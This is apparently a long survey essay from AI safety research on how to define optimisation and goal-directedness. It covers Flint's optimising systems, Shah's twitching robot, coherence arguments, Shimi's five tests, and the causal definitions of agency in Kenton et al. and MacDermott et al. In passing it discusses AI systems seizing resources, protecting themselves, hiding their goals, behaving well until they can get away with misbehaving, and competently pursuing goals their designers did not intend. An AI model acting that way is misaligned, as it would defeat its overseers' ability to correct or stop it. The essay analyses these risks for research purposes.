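Shin plays the same role here as the salmon does with Scheffler's cat. Both affect only the imagined situation, so they spoil a comparison meant to tell us about the actual one. This suggests that the problem is defining what a system is doing by what would happen otherwise, not the details of any one formula.

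One reader replied that Filan may be optimising for something slightly different, such as winning by himself. Since one could invent a goal to fit any behaviour, the reader would allow only simple goals. The reader then gives a harder case, in which Alice has spent her life in a room with a button that destroys beautiful paintings. The people outside have given her overwhelming evidence that it creates them. She presses it because she loves paintings, but anyone who inferred her goal from the results would conclude that she hates them. To avoid this mistake, we have to know what she believes, and we can't learn that from the outcome.

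### Flint's optimising system

In *The ground of optimization*, Alex Flint defines an optimising system to include both whatever changes and whatever changes it, so he doesn't need to identify a separate part that does the optimising. The system must tend to move from any configuration, or possible arrangement, in a large set (the basin of attraction) to one in a smaller set (the target set), and must keep doing so if something disturbs it on the way.

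One of his examples is a program that calculates the square root of 2. It starts with a guess and repeatedly adjusts it to reduce the error. If someone replaces the current guess with another number while the program is running, it still arrives at the right answer. Most programs would crash or give a wrong result after such a change. Similarly, if we remove some walls from a building site at night, the builders will replace them in the morning. Balls rolling on a billiard table and a satellite in orbit are not optimising systems. If we move one of the balls, they will probably come to rest in different places, and if we push the satellite into a new orbit, it stays there.

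The bottle cap fails Flint's definition as well. The basin and the target set both consist of the configurations in which all the water is in the bottle, so the system never moves from a larger set to a smaller one. If one molecule gets out, nothing brings it back. This is a better reason to exclude the cap than its simplicity, because it doesn't depend on a language of description and it identifies something the cap can't do. But it doesn't exclude some similar objects, such as a hinged bin lid that falls shut whenever someone lifts it. The lid has a basin and a smaller target set, and it recovers from disturbances.

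Flint would have to accept the lid, because he accepts the ball. A ball in a valley rolls to the bottom from any point on the slopes, and it still gets there if we move it on the way. He calls this a weak degree of optimisation, because the ball can recover from only a few kinds of disturbance. A fence across the slope would stop it, but a robot with the goal of getting the ball to the bottom could lift it over. Flint thinks many intermediate systems lie between the ball alone and the ball with the robot, and he sees no point at which optimisation begins.

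Dennett made the same move with his improved thermostat, but Flint's case is easier to defend because he doesn't claim that the ball has beliefs or is an agent. He treats agents as a subset of optimising systems, and says that a tree is an optimising system but not an agent. So the objection that a ball isn't an agent is not a counterexample.

He also describes a property, which he calls retargetability, that may help to separate agents from balls. A tiny change to the robot's memory could make it carry the ball to the top of the hill instead, and it would overcome obstacles just as well, whereas no tiny change to the ball would make it roll somewhere else. This matters in practice because someone could give the robot a new goal by accident or on purpose.

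Flint declines to answer Filan's question about the liver. A person who earns money forms an optimising system together with the economy, and the liver is a necessary part of that system. But Flint thinks asking whether the liver does the optimising is like asking whether the planet or the star does the orbiting.

This answer creates a problem in the Go example. Filan thinks that on Flint's definition he is optimising to win, at least against a weaker opponent. But the system includes Shin, so it would tend towards a win even if Filan played at random. Flint can say that the room as a whole is an optimising system, but he can't answer our original question of whether Filan is trying to win.

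### What to do with an unwelcome case

Filan responds to the bottle cap by looking for a definition that refers to how a system works inside. He considers gradient ascent an optimisation algorithm because he can tell from its steps that each one improves the result a little. Such a definition would suit an engineer who has the code and wants to know what it does without running it. It could also handle Alice, if her beliefs can be found in her head. But nobody seems to have produced such a definition, and Filan later wrote that, as far as he knew, his question about the right definition was still unanswered.

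Flint accepts the ball as an example of optimization. The research group Dovetail does too in *Defining optimization*, but concedes that systems like the ball are not very impressive examples and that agents are the more interesting class. This approach works well for predicting what happens after a disturbance, and for systems such as trees, in which no single part controls the rest.

Flint's definition is less useful for deciding which dangers need which precautions. A critical review of *The ground of optimization* notes that pandemics and runaway global warming also count as optimising systems, but they call for very different precautions from a dangerous AI. The reviewer thinks that Flint has left out learning. An agent can steer many different worlds towards an outcome without knowing in advance which of them it is in, whereas the ball reaches its end point only in a valley. This objection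 is stronger than saying that balls don't seem like agents, because it gives a purpose for which Flint's category is too broad.

A third response is to make the definition broad on purpose. A commenter in an online discussion proposed the term "outcome influencing system" for anything that uses its capabilities to bring about what it prefers. The commenter wanted one term for AI systems, people and organisations, so that the same analysis would cover a risky AI and the company that builds it. The definition also includes the bottle cap, since keeping the water in is in some sense its preference. The commenter finds this frustrating, but would rather include too much and sort it afterwards.

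The argument for doing so is that something can be dangerous without being an optimiser. A program that breaks into one type of server by following a fixed script does no searching, so Filan's definition might well exclude it. Someone who used that definition to decide what to worry about would then overlook the program.

If a cap has preferences, however, the word "preferences" no longer excludes anything, so all the distinctions have to come from the sorting. The commenter begins sorting by noting that the cap's abilities are extremely fragile, because it can't put itself back on after someone unscrews it. Flint excludes the cap for much the same reason. A safety inspector could sensibly start with the commenter's long list, but would then need something like Flint's test to find which things on it will recover when somebody tries to stop them.

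## The twitching robot: a dispute over how to test a definition of goals

In 2018 the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah pointed out that any behaviour can be described as the perfect pursuit of a goal. His examples include a robot that only twitches. The dispute that followed began with mathematics but soon turned to how to test a definition of goal-directedness, and how much it matters whether the definition agrees with intuition.

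### A goal for every behaviour

Suppose somebody wires the robot's motors to a random number generator, and it twitches left or right ten times. There are 1,024 possible sequences. Once we see which one occurs, we can define a utility function over histories that gives that sequence the value 1 and all the others 0. The robot maximises this function, because no other sequence would have scored higher. Under Yudkowsky's measure, the twitching would even count as 10 bits of optimisation.

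If the robot breaks down after four twitches, we choose a function that values breaking down at exactly that moment. One reader called this the "Texas Sharpshooter Utility Function", after the marksman who fires at a barn and then paints a target around the holes.

Shah's formal version applies to a policy, which is a rule that fixes what a system does after every possible history. If h is the history so far and a is an action, then:

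U(h, a) = 1 if the policy takes action a after h, and 0 otherwise

A system that follows the policy earns one point at every step, which is the most it can get. A researcher who had co-written an earlier paper with this kind of construction pointed out that the policy might make a system switch itself off after three steps. That system would earn only three points, while one that disobeyed once and kept running might earn hundreds. The function therefore has to give zero points for every step after the first departure from the policy. Shah replied that he had assumed the system runs forever, in which case either version works.

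The twitching robot maximises some utility function, but that doesn't mean it wants to twitch. Shah agrees that a superintelligent machine that wanted to twitch as much as possible would be dangerous, since it might seize resources to keep itself going. The robot, a random number generator connected to some motors, won't do that. Both machines maximise a utility function, so maximising one can't distinguish a system with goals from one without them.

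### What the theorem leaves out

Shah was responding to an argument about advanced AI. Suppose someone prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries, and cherries to apples, and will pay a penny for each swap. A trader can offer them one swap after another until they hold the fruit they started with and have lost three pennies. Coherence arguments use cases like this to defend certain axioms about preferences. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that anyone who satisfies their axioms chooses as if to maximise expected utility, the probability-weighted average of the utilities of the possible outcomes. People shouldn't expect to catch a superintelligent machine in mistakes it could notice itself, so it should look to them like a maximiser of expected utility. Many researchers think such maximisers are dangerous.

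Shah accepts that the machine would look like a maximiser, but the twitching robot looks like one too. He thinks the danger comes from goal-directed behaviour, which the theorem doesn't imply. Stephen Omohundro, for example, had assumed that systems have goals when he argued that systems with very different goals would all have reason to protect themselves and acquire resources, aims that researchers call convergent instrumental subgoals. Shah believes that people may well build goal-directed machines, but he says this is a prediction about people that no theorem about preferences can establish.

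Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematics of AI alignment, agreed with the logic but doubted that Yudkowsky, whose writing Shah had criticised, ever held the view in question. She read Yudkowsky as claiming only that expected utility is the right model for an agent if the agent is goal-directed. Yudkowsky later objected that Shah had missed how the argument works in practice. He argued that developers usually train AI systems in settings that reward later outcomes, and that this training would eliminate a system that kept trading fruit in circles, even if it might in theory prefer histories with circular trades.

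Another participant answered that this divides the argument into the claim that the system cares about outcomes and the claim that a highly competent system that cares about outcomes will be dangerous. Training is a good reason to believe the first claim, but coherence is not. The participant imagined a mock stock market run by a class of teenagers who don't care about their pretend money and only want prices to show funny numbers such as 666. The market would be full of easy profits that nobody took. Someone replied that these players would soon run out of money, leaving the market to the coherent ones. That reply is right about markets, but only because people who don't look after their money lose it there. *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, from AI Impacts, similarly argues that there is a pressure towards goals, even if there is no proof that every system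 must have them.

### A round trip to Berkeley

Richard Ngo's *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019) examines what it would mean for behaviour to be incoherent. The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms concern hypothetical preferences at a single moment, whereas people observe what a system does over time. Ngo takes an example from Yudkowsky in which a traveller pays $50 to go from San Francisco to San Jose, $50 to go on to Berkeley, and $50 to return to San Francisco.

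Suppose the traveller cares only about where they are, and could have stayed put at each stage. Let F, J and B be the values in dollars of being in San Francisco, San Jose and Berkeley. The three payments then imply:

J ≥ F + 50

B ≥ J + 50

F ≥ B + 50

Together these give F ≥ F + 150, which is impossible, so the traveller is incoherent. But if the traveller's preferences are about whole histories, they may like round trips. On that reading no series of choices could be incoherent, for the same reason that the twitching robot is a perfect maximiser.

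Ngo finds three problems with the obvious remedy, which is to allow only preferences about states of the world at a given moment. First, no theorem requires an agent to keep the same utility function over time, although he expects a very capable machine to protect its own. Second, the remedy excludes ordinary goals. A writer might want to write a book that somebody reads every year for a thousand years, and no single moment contains enough information to show whether the writer succeeded. Shah's example is a musician who wants to play a whole song and would not be satisfied with playing the last note while falsely believing they had played the rest. Third, the traveller never returns to exactly the same state, because they are older, perhaps sunburnt, and remember the trip. Even a preference about states can therefore make the journey look coherent.

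People normally ignore such differences because they don't care about them. We can't use a theorem to decide which differences to ignore, so any useful test of coherence has to rely on what humans consider important. Ngo concluded that "goal-directedness" would be a better term because it is "more upfront about being inherently subjective". He later added that he was no longer confident his two definitions of coherence were useful, but that he still stood by his overall argument.

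The book and the song count against the remedy by both standards. They are plainly goals, and someone who used the remedy would predict the author's or the musician's behavior incorrectly.

### Only simple goals?

Shah had also suggested that a utility function written explicitly into a program has to be fairly simple, and that simple utility functions seem especially likely to produce goal-directed behaviour. Ronny Fernandez developed a version of this idea in *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*. He imagines sending someone a computer program that predicts the robot. One program just prints "twitch" over and over. Another models the whole world, works out the consequences of every possible movement, and selects the movements that the robot's utility function scores as 1. The second program is far longer but predicts nothing extra. Fernandez calls a system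 goal-directed if the best way to predict it is to treat it as maximising expected utility, which is true of a chess program but not of the robot or a bottle cap.

This is close to the comparison that Orseau and colleagues made with triangles on a grid. The standard is how useful a description is, and it excludes the twitching robot without relying on our intuitions about the robot.

Shah replied that many of his relatives have no better way to predict a laptop than to treat it as pursuing some goal, yet they needn't worry that it will take over the world. He objected because a definition that covers laptops doesn't support arguments about the risks of AI, not because laptops don't seem like agents. Someone else responded that a mouse is clearly goal-directed without being dangerous, and that danger depends on how powerful an optimiser the system is under the best model of it.

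Fernandez had offered two tests, and the laptop is a problem for only one. If "best" means the easiest model for a particular person to use, the answer depends on how much that person knows. If it means the shortest program that makes the predictions, it doesn't matter what the relatives know, and a laptop would presumably not count.

Another commenter noticed a practical drawback of the second test. Suppose an engineer has a design for a machine and wants to know whether the machine might deceive her. To find out whether it is best modelled as a maximiser, she would have to calculate what it would do and compare this with what various maximisers would do. By then she could look for the deception directly, so the definition would save her no work even if it is correct.

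### Five tests

Shah had never defined "goal-directed". He said openly that he was relying on fuzzy intuitions. In January 2021 Adam Shimi, Michele Campolo and Joe Collman published a literature review that tried to do better. They collected the intuitions about goal-directedness that recur in research on AI alignment and elsewhere, including Dennett's philosophy and the neuroscience of habit, and turned them into five tests for any proposed definition:

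- Goals: the definition must not allow every utility function to count as a goal.
- Explainability: it should provide a way to explain systems by their goals, and the more goal-directed a system is, the more this should improve on a mechanical explanation.
- Generalisation: a more goal-directed system should adapt better when its environment changes.
- Far-sightedness: a more goal-directed system should consider consequences over a longer period.
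- Competence: a goal-directed system needs only a minimal ability to reach its goal, but it should pursue the goal more efficiently the more goal-directed it is.

The twitching robot prompted the first test. The third has the widest support, since psychologists have long distinguished goal-directed behaviour, which is flexible and takes effort, from habits, which are quick but fail when circumstances change. The competence test is based on the idea that a bad chess player may be trying as hard to win as a good one.

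Shimi and colleagues found the intuition about far-sightedness almost entirely in work on AI alignment. Neither Dennett nor the neuroscientists would deny that a system had a goal merely because it ignored the distant future. Shimi and colleagues suggest that alignment researchers care about long timescales because the dangers they have in mind, such as a machine that behaves well until it can get away with behaving badly, require planning ahead. If that's right, one of the five intuitions was always a requirement set by what researchers want to use the definition for.

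They then applied the tests to four proposals. The first was Dennett's intentional stance, and the second was a formal version of it along the lines Fernandez suggested. The third was Ngo's list of six traits: self-awareness, planning, choosing plans by their outcomes, sensitivity to large and long-term effects, internal unity, and flexibility.

The fourth was Kosoy's measure of "goal-directed intelligence". A policy π has at least g bits of it if there is a utility function U and a set of prior beliefs ζ such that every policy π′ that achieves at least as much expected utility satisfies:

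K(π′) ≥ D(ζ₀‖ζ) + K(U) + g

K is the length of the shortest program for something, and D measures how far the beliefs depart from a standard starting point ζ₀. If the goal takes 30 bits to describe, the beliefs add 20, and g is 100, any program that matches the policy must be at least 150 bits long. This measure handles the twitching robot well, because a utility function that singles out its exact movements takes about as many bits to describe as the movements themselves, and so gives the robot a score of about zero.

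The table summarises the results. The review discusses the formal version of the intentional stance only where it differs from Dennett's.

| Test | Intentional stance | Formal version | Ngo's six traits | Kosoy's measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goals | Weak: doesn't say what a goal is | Better: simple utility functions, though "simple" lacks a definition | Built from the system's own concepts, so hard to assess | A utility function with prior beliefs |
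| Explainability | Strong | As for the intentional stance | Satisfactory | Clear only for a perfect score |
| Generalisation | Good | As for the intentional stance | Good | Good |
| Far-sightedness | Not addressed | As for the intentional stance | Explicitly required | Not addressed |
| Competence | Good | As for the intentional stance | Good | Strong |

Shimi and colleagues concluded that the formal version of the intentional stance and Kosoy's measure were the most promising. This is a little surprising, because neither covers far-sightedness, and Ngo's list of traits did reasonably well or better on every test. They mainly objected that Ngo's list describes how goal-directedness arises in a system but is less useful for predicting what the system will do. So even here, a judgement about usefulness decided the matter, not the tests based on intuition.

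Ngo defended his emphasis on the same ground. He pointed out that nobody yet had a machine with general intelligence to observe, so people needed to know which kinds of training would produce dangerous goals. A machine might also hide its goals, making its past behaviour a poor guide. And if a dangerous machine did appear, its makers would have to know what to change. Shimi also wanted a definition that would help with AI risk, but he wanted to use it to answer different questions. He replied that a good definition should let researchers examine a system's internals as well as its behaviour, and that they needed it before they could study how goals emerge.

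### Intuitions as data or as a guide

Shimi and colleagues justified their tests by citing Kosoy's suggestion that intuitions are to philosophy roughly what experimental data are to science. On this view, a definition should mostly agree with intuitions in simple and obvious cases, and may contradict one only if it has a solid basis in most of the others.

Comparing intuitions to instrument readings, like Yudkowsky's view of categories, explains why one odd result shouldn't be enough to reject a definition. But a thermometer's readings don't normally depend on what a physicist already believes about heat, whereas many of the intuitions in the review came from researchers with their own theories about goals. Physicists can also check one instrument against others. Intuitions about agency badly need a similar check, since nearly everyone who watched Heider and Simmel's film misread it in the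 same way.

Daniel Kokotajlo, another researcher concerned with AI risk, criticised the method in a comment on the review. He preferred to look for a definition that makes the standard arguments about AI risk work. If none existed, he wrote, that would be good news, because the arguments would be wrong. He later added that a test against intuition might reject definitions that "work fine for the AI risk arguments". He thought intuitions should help researchers decide where to look and which definitions to take seriously at first, but definitions should not have to match them.

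Kokotajlo also asked why the review had left out the obvious definition. In the standard case, a goal-directed system represents some way the world could be, considers various plans, and follows the one that seems most likely to bring it about. Other systems are goal-directed if they are relevantly similar to this one. He liked the phrase "relevantly similar" because it forces people to say why they are asking whether a system is goal-directed.

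Shimi answered that he shared the ultimate aim, but he thought it would be extremely hard to show that no concept could make the arguments work. He was betting that the concepts people already had in mind were representative, so that if the arguments failed once those concepts were made precise, this would be strong evidence against the arguments in general. Kokotajlo replied that a failed, determined search for a concept that rescued the arguments would be even better evidence. He seems right, because an argument that fails with the concept its supporters had in mind can succeed with a slightly different one, so a critic who tests only the original concept has done little to refute the argument.

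### Starting from the danger

Shimi then explained in an essay why he had stopped working backwards from the arguments. He had tried it with Omohundro's claim that a system with goals will improve itself. The argument relies on the idea that a goal-directed system does things that make it better at reaching its goal. But that is the intuition he was trying to make precise, so he learned nothing new about it from the argument. He found the same with Omohundro's other claims. He therefore proposed to define goal-directedness first, test the definition against intuitions, and only then see whether the arguments about risk hold.

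Ngo was unconvinced that these were separate methods. Someone who begins with intuitions has to choose which ones to use. Intuitions about ordinary people will miss a lot, and intuitions about superintelligent machines already come from thinking about the danger. He also thought Shimi was wrong to expect agency to rest on a fundamental property. Nobody has a formal definition of a table or of democracy, and Ngo saw no reason to expect one of agency. He recommended treating agency as a loose cluster of traits and working out which are most useful to include, as philosophers do in conceptual engineering.

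As he described it, we would start from the belief that people could build machines that are dangerous in a way that involves something like agency. We would then ask what kinds of thinking such machines would share, such as long-term planning. Among these, we would look for traits that add a lot to the danger but little to the machine's abilities, and try to design training that prevents those traits. It would hardly matter whether the resulting list of traits matched what anyone means by "agency".

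Shimi conceded that his distinction between the two methods had been getting shakier. He kept the idea of a core concept that researchers could adapt to different problems, but in a later essay he said he had been wrong to object to starting from the applications, and thanked John Wentworth for pressing him on this. The essay lists four purposes that a definition of goal-directedness should serve, each of which constrains the definition.

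The first job concerns convergent subgoals, such as self-protection and gathering resources. High goal-directedness should be necessary for a system to have these subgoals, but it need not be sufficient. A chess program could therefore be highly goal-directed without having them. Chess programs seem entirely devoted to winning but have not, as one commenter noted, tried to shut down other programs to free up computing power.

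The definition's second purpose is to replace the assumption of perfect play. Theorists often reason about optimal policies because they are easy to analyse, but nobody can build one for most real tasks. Even AlphaGo isn't strictly optimal. The definition should cover systems that are good at their tasks but not optimal, and perhaps an average chess player, without covering every system.

The third job concerns Filan's worry that training may accidentally produce a program that is itself an optimiser. Hubinger and colleagues had described the risks of such programs, and Shimi wanted goal-directedness to be sufficient for their arguments to apply, even to systems that don't search explicitly.

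Finally, an approval-directed system, which does what its overseer would approve of, should count as less goal-directed than a pure maximiser. Shimi shared this intuition but admitted he couldn't yet give a convincing reason for it. So the list of uses included an item based on intuition, though intuition served there as Kokotajlo had suggested, as a hint about where to look.

By the end, Shimi and his critics agreed that a definition may contradict intuition if it is useful for the arguments about risk. They had not agreed on a definition, or on whether there is a core concept for researchers to find. Shah still doubted that the explainability test, a large part of the case for the intentional stance, had much to do with risk.

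It is also risky to choose a definition because it makes an argument work. If "goal-directed" means "has whatever it takes to seek power", the claim that only goal-directed systems seek power is true by definition and uninformative. The definition has to let people identify goal-directed systems before they misbehave. This requirement is stricter than Kokotajlo's, and it is the same one that Fernandez's proposal had trouble meeting.

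Later attempts to measure goal-directedness involve the same choice of standards. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) criticise a formal measure by MacDermott and colleagues, partly because it gives unintuitive results in "pathological cases" and partly because nobody can compute it in other cases. The second objection is more serious for anyone who wants to use the measure. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that no measure of goal-directedness is objective, because each only shows how well a formal model fits a system. They would like researchers to study how goal-directed behaviour emerges in simulations.

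*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) avoids the twitching robot by fixing the goal in advance. The experimenter sets a task, such as building a tower of a certain height from blocks, and separately measures the abilities it requires, such as judging the height of each block. The score is then:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of abilities − random result)

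If random moves would earn 2 points, full use of the model's abilities would earn 10, and the model earns 6, it scores 0.5. A clumsy model can still score 1 if it uses its abilities fully, which agrees with the intuition about bad chess players. Nobody can invent a goal afterwards to fit the result. But the score measures only how fully a model uses its abilities on a task someone else has set, so a low score could mean that the model has no goals or is pursuing a different goal.

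### Does anyone need a precise definition?

Everyone in this dispute assumed that a clearer concept would help. A more recent essay, *We are confused about agency*, argues that its title, a common saying among researchers in agent foundations (the mathematical study of ideal and artificial agents), is probably wrong. Statistics, economics, game theory and other fields already have powerful concepts for describing agents. The essay compares agency to life, which has some general principles, such as evolution, and many different mechanisms. On this view, agency may be intricate without being confusing, and researchers should concentrate on narrower puzzles, such as how to make a machine reliably let people correct it.

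One commenter replied that the saying means something else. In this commenter's view, the leading theory, expected utility maximisation, has enough anomalies to suggest that a better one is waiting. Physics before Einstein was in a similar position, with equations for space and time that worked well but were fundamentally mistaken. The essay's author answered that the theory works well for ideal agents, and that there is no reason to expect an equally elegant one for agents with limited time and memory. The author added that making AI safe is more like landing on the moon than discovering relativity, because the aim is to achieve something, not to understand it. Another participant thought that, if the goal is like a moon landing, researchers had only got about as far as the basic rocket equation.

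Another reply used the comparison with life against the essay. Biologists before Darwin also had a large body of knowledge. After Linnaeus had classified the species, a biologist might have thought the confusion was over and been unable to imagine what was still missing. This is a fair warning, but it applies to any field at any time, so it can't show that the study of agency is missing something in particular. It also doesn't show that a definition would help, since Darwin's theory changed biology enormously even though biologists still don't agree on a definition of life.

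In a related exchange, someone listed about twenty things and asked which were agents. Another participant, who regarded agents as a cluster with no sharp boundary, answered for fun. The participant judged the easy cases by intuition. A steered rocket, a nematode worm, a dog and Amazon were agents, evolution by natural selection was not, and a thermostat was at most a very weak agent. But for the membrane of *E. coli*, the United Kingdom, and the whole of humanity over the past thousand years, which were harder to classify, the participant instead said how useful it would be to think of them as agents.

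A critic objected that intuitions about agents are strong but difficult to make rigorous, and that giving up on rigour is a serious loss when safety is at stake. The participant agreed that this was true for some plans. People who want to build a machine that cares directly about the interests of all agents need to be able to say what an agent is. But people can investigate whether a particular machine learns, makes plans and steers towards a narrow target without deciding whether to call it an agent.

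## The trained neural network: definitions by adaptation

Engineers usually train a neural network by adjusting its internal numbers, called weights, until it does well at some task. They then freeze the weights and use the network. A network trained this way can play Go better than any human or steer a robot through a crowded warehouse. But *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes a definition under which such a network is generally not an agent, although the training process that produced it is.

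Under a definition by adaptation, an agent is a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. A firm is an agent because it sets its price to make the most profit, and would set another if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

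This definition handles Filan's examples well. His liver would work the same way if he earned his money differently, so it isn't pursuing a high bank balance. Filan would still choose different Go moves if the rules changed, even with a champion waiting to take over from him. He therefore counts as trying to win, even though his side would probably win without him.

### A mouse on ice

Kenton and colleagues make the definition exact with causal graphs, diagrams in which an arrow from one variable to another means that changing the first can change the second. In their main example, a mouse starts in the middle of three squares and decides to go left or right (D). Because the floor is icy, the mouse's final position (X) is the square it chose with probability p = 0.75, and otherwise it slips the other way. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9, and U is 1 if the mouse gets it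 and 0 if not. The arrows run from D to X and from X to U.

The mouse's chances of getting the cheese are:

going right: pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.7

going left: (1 − p)q + p(1 − q) = 0.225 + 0.075 = 0.3

A sensible mouse goes right, but so would a clockwork toy that can only roll right, and the graph so far is the same for both. Kenton and colleagues therefore pair each variable with a second variable, its mechanism, which describes how the first depends on the variables before it. The mechanism of X is p, the mechanism of U is q, and the mechanism of D is the mouse's decision rule.

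An experimenter can change q to 0.1 and leave it there for many rounds, so that the mouse has time to learn. Going left now succeeds 70% of the time. If the mouse switches to the left, the experimenter draws an arrow from the mechanism of U to the mechanism of D. The toy keeps rolling right, so it gets no such arrow. The change has to last because even a very clever mouse could not adapt if the experimenter secretly moved the cheese in a single round.

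A system can respond to a change without being an agent, as a puddle does when it freezes in cold weather. The experimenter therefore also checks how the system responds when its behaviour has no effects. If the mouse lands in a random square whatever it does, it has no reason to consider where the cheese usually is, so its decision rule should stop depending on q. The puddle would freeze whether or not freezing had any consequences, so it doesn't freeze in order to bring them about.

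A similar check separates goals from means. If the mouse's chance of getting cheese no longer depends on where it stands, it should stop responding to how slippery the ice is, because its position mattered only as a means to the cheese.

Kenton and colleagues prove that this procedure finds the right decisions and goals, but only under several assumptions. One is that agents always make the best choice available to them, which real mice don't. They also describe a case where a person and a robot assistant share a single goal, and the procedure wrongly identifies one agent instead of two. This fits intuition poorly and is a practical problem for anyone who wants to know whether the robot has misunderstood the person.

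### The thermostat and its designer

Suppose somebody alters a heater so that it cools the room. Its thermostat will still switch it on when the room is cold, making the room colder. The thermostat doesn't adapt, so on this definition it is not an agent. But if its designers had known that the heater would cool the room, they would probably have built the thermostat to switch it on when the room was warm. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent.

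One could object that this shows only that the designers are agents, which nobody doubted. The rock in the pipe would also be part of an agent if a plumber had picked it out of a pile because it fitted.

In reinforcement learning, the designer is an algorithm. A program tries out actions and receives rewards, and the algorithm adjusts the program's weights to make the rewarded actions more likely. If engineers reversed a robot's controls before training, the training process would adapt by producing a different network. If they reversed the controls afterwards, the frozen network generally wouldn't adapt and would keep steering as though nothing had changed.

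Kenton and colleagues admit that having to consider how a system came to exist may seem inconvenient. They defend the requirement as an "important insight", because simple agents often owe much of their goal-directedness to whatever created them.

The definition also helped Kenton and colleagues find a gap in a safety argument. One of them, Tom Everitt, had earlier worked on a way to stop recommendation systems from pushing people towards extreme views. The system would be rewarded for the clicks predicted by a model of the user instead of for real clicks. A causal graph of this design seemed to show that the system would have no incentive to change anyone's opinions. Kenton and colleagues asked what would happen if people reacted differently to the recommendations. If engineers had built the user model from records of past clicks, the model would change too, and training would then produce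 a different policy. The system would be adapting to how its recommendations influence people, which the design was supposed to prevent. The original graph did not show this, so finding it is good evidence for the definition by the standard of use.

### A capable network that no longer learns

In a forum post also called *Discovering Agents*, the researchers write that they are particularly concerned about agents that pursue a goal their designers don't want. Their definition should therefore help people notice such agents.

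Suppose engineers train a robot to fetch cheese in buildings where the cheese always lies beside a yellow lamp. Its network learns to go to the lamp, getting around furniture and opening doors on the way. The engineers then freeze the network's weights and sell the robot. In a customer's house, the lamp is upstairs and the cheese is in the kitchen, and the robot goes upstairs to the lamp.

Under this definition, the frozen network isn't an agent, but the network together with its training is. The goal of that combined system is the cheese, because training would have produced a different network if the cheese had been somewhere else. The customer can't learn from either answer that the robot will look for lamps, even though this is a clear case of a machine competently pursuing a goal that its designers didn't want.

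Kenton and colleagues could reply that they want to find risks before anyone trains a system, which the forum post gives as an aim. The training process is the right thing to examine for that purpose, as the recommendation example shows. But a frozen network can pursue a bad goal for years without learning anything new, so somebody deciding whether to switch off a running machine needs to know what it will do now.

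The essay *Think carefully before calling RL policies agents* recommends calling a trained network a "policy" unless there is a specific reason to think it is agentic. This is sensible because the word "agent" can lead people to assume, without checking, that a network has goals. But under the essay's advice a particular policy might still turn out to be agentic, while the rule about frozen weights would exclude most networks before anyone has examined them.

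The rule is also ambiguous, because people use "adapt" in more than one sense. *Feedback is central to agency* contrasts a car that follows a fixed list of turns with one that uses sensors to avoid other vehicles, and calls only the second adaptive. The cheese robot adapts constantly in this sense. Kenton and colleagues say a system adapts only if the mapping from what it senses to what it does changes.

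Yet they count people as agents partly because we can tell people that their actions now have different consequences. We can also tell a language model whose weights are fixed that somebody has swapped two buttons, and it may well press the other one. If the message is just another input to a fixed rule, the model hasn't adapted, but one could describe a person's response the same way. Kagan and colleagues had the same difficulty when they tried to separate a memristor's state from its rule.

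van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024) propose another threshold for artificial agents. A system's accessible history, its adaptive repertoire and its environment must always influence both its actions and its goals. Whether a frozen language model reaches this threshold seems to depend on whether its conversation so far counts as history.

A reader commenting on *Discovering Agents* thought "agent" carries too many associations and "consequentialist" would be a better name for what the definition covers. Few people have firm intuitions about whether a thermostat is a consequentialist, so the new name would remove much of the conflict with intuition, though it wouldn't help the customer whose robot has gone upstairs.

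A later post, *Agency from a causal perspective*, suggests the more useful approach of measuring how well a system performs with and without a given change, and recording which changes it can cope with. The cheese robot can cope with someone moving the furniture but not the cheese. The customer learns much more from this than from being told whether the robot is an agent.

### A score for the mouse

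*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024), which shares two authors with the 2022 definition, proposes a measure that also applies to frozen networks. It objects that nobody has said what makes a variable a mechanism. The same mouse counts as an agent only if the modeller draws its decision rule as a separate variable, even though the graph without that variable describes the same situation. The paper therefore returns to Dennett's intentional stance and calculates how much taking that stance helps to predict a system.

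They start by choosing a decision and a possible goal. For each level of success the system could achieve, they work out the most random way of behaving that would achieve it, so as to assume as little as possible about the system. Among these models they pick the one that best predicts what the system does, and compare it with blind guessing among n options:

goal-directedness = average of ln(probability the model gives to the action taken) − ln(1/n)

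Suppose a mouse can see whether the cheese is on the left or the right, and goes towards it 80% of the time. The best model assigns probability 0.8 to going towards the cheese, so its average log probability is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2, or about −0.50. Blind guessing gives ln ½, or about −0.69. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, and one that moves at random scores 0.

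A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69. MacDermott and colleagues say they could give such a mouse a negative score, but they think the present version captures how unlikely the result is to be an accident. For the same reason, a system can score lower just because its task gets easier. In a small simulated world with a cliff, an optimal policy scored 37.8 when the target was one square and 21.4 when it was two. As with Orseau and colleagues' triangle, the score measures the evidence for a goal, and success is weaker evidence when there are more ways to succeed.

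The measure can avoid the problem of the twitching robot, because the researcher can choose a goal that doesn't include the system's own movements. If the twitching affects nothing else, the robot scores 0 for any such goal. But if she chooses a goal defined by the movements themselves, any system that always does the same thing in the same situation gets the highest possible score. MacDermott and colleagues therefore think that measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it writes would tell us little.

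During its training, the cheese robot would score about equally well for wanting cheese and for wanting lamps, since the two were always together. MacDermott and colleagues accept that their measure covers only the situations in which someone has observed the system. They suggest that deliberately changing the situation, as Kenton and colleagues do, might separate a system's true goals from goals that only fit its behavior so far. If so, both approaches are needed, because someone has to move the lamp away from the cheese and then measure which one the robot goes to.

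### Missing cheese and a second mouse

Rajcic and Søgaard's complaints about this measure's strange results and about its practical limits deserve separate answers.

The strange results come from variations on the mouse example. In one, there is no cheese, so every way of moving is equally good at getting it, and wandering looks the same as searching. In another, a stone that can't move replaces the mouse. In a third, the mouse ends up in a black hole whichever way it turns. Rajcic and Søgaard think these cases show that the definition is too broad, because any behaviour is optimal for a goal that the system can't affect.

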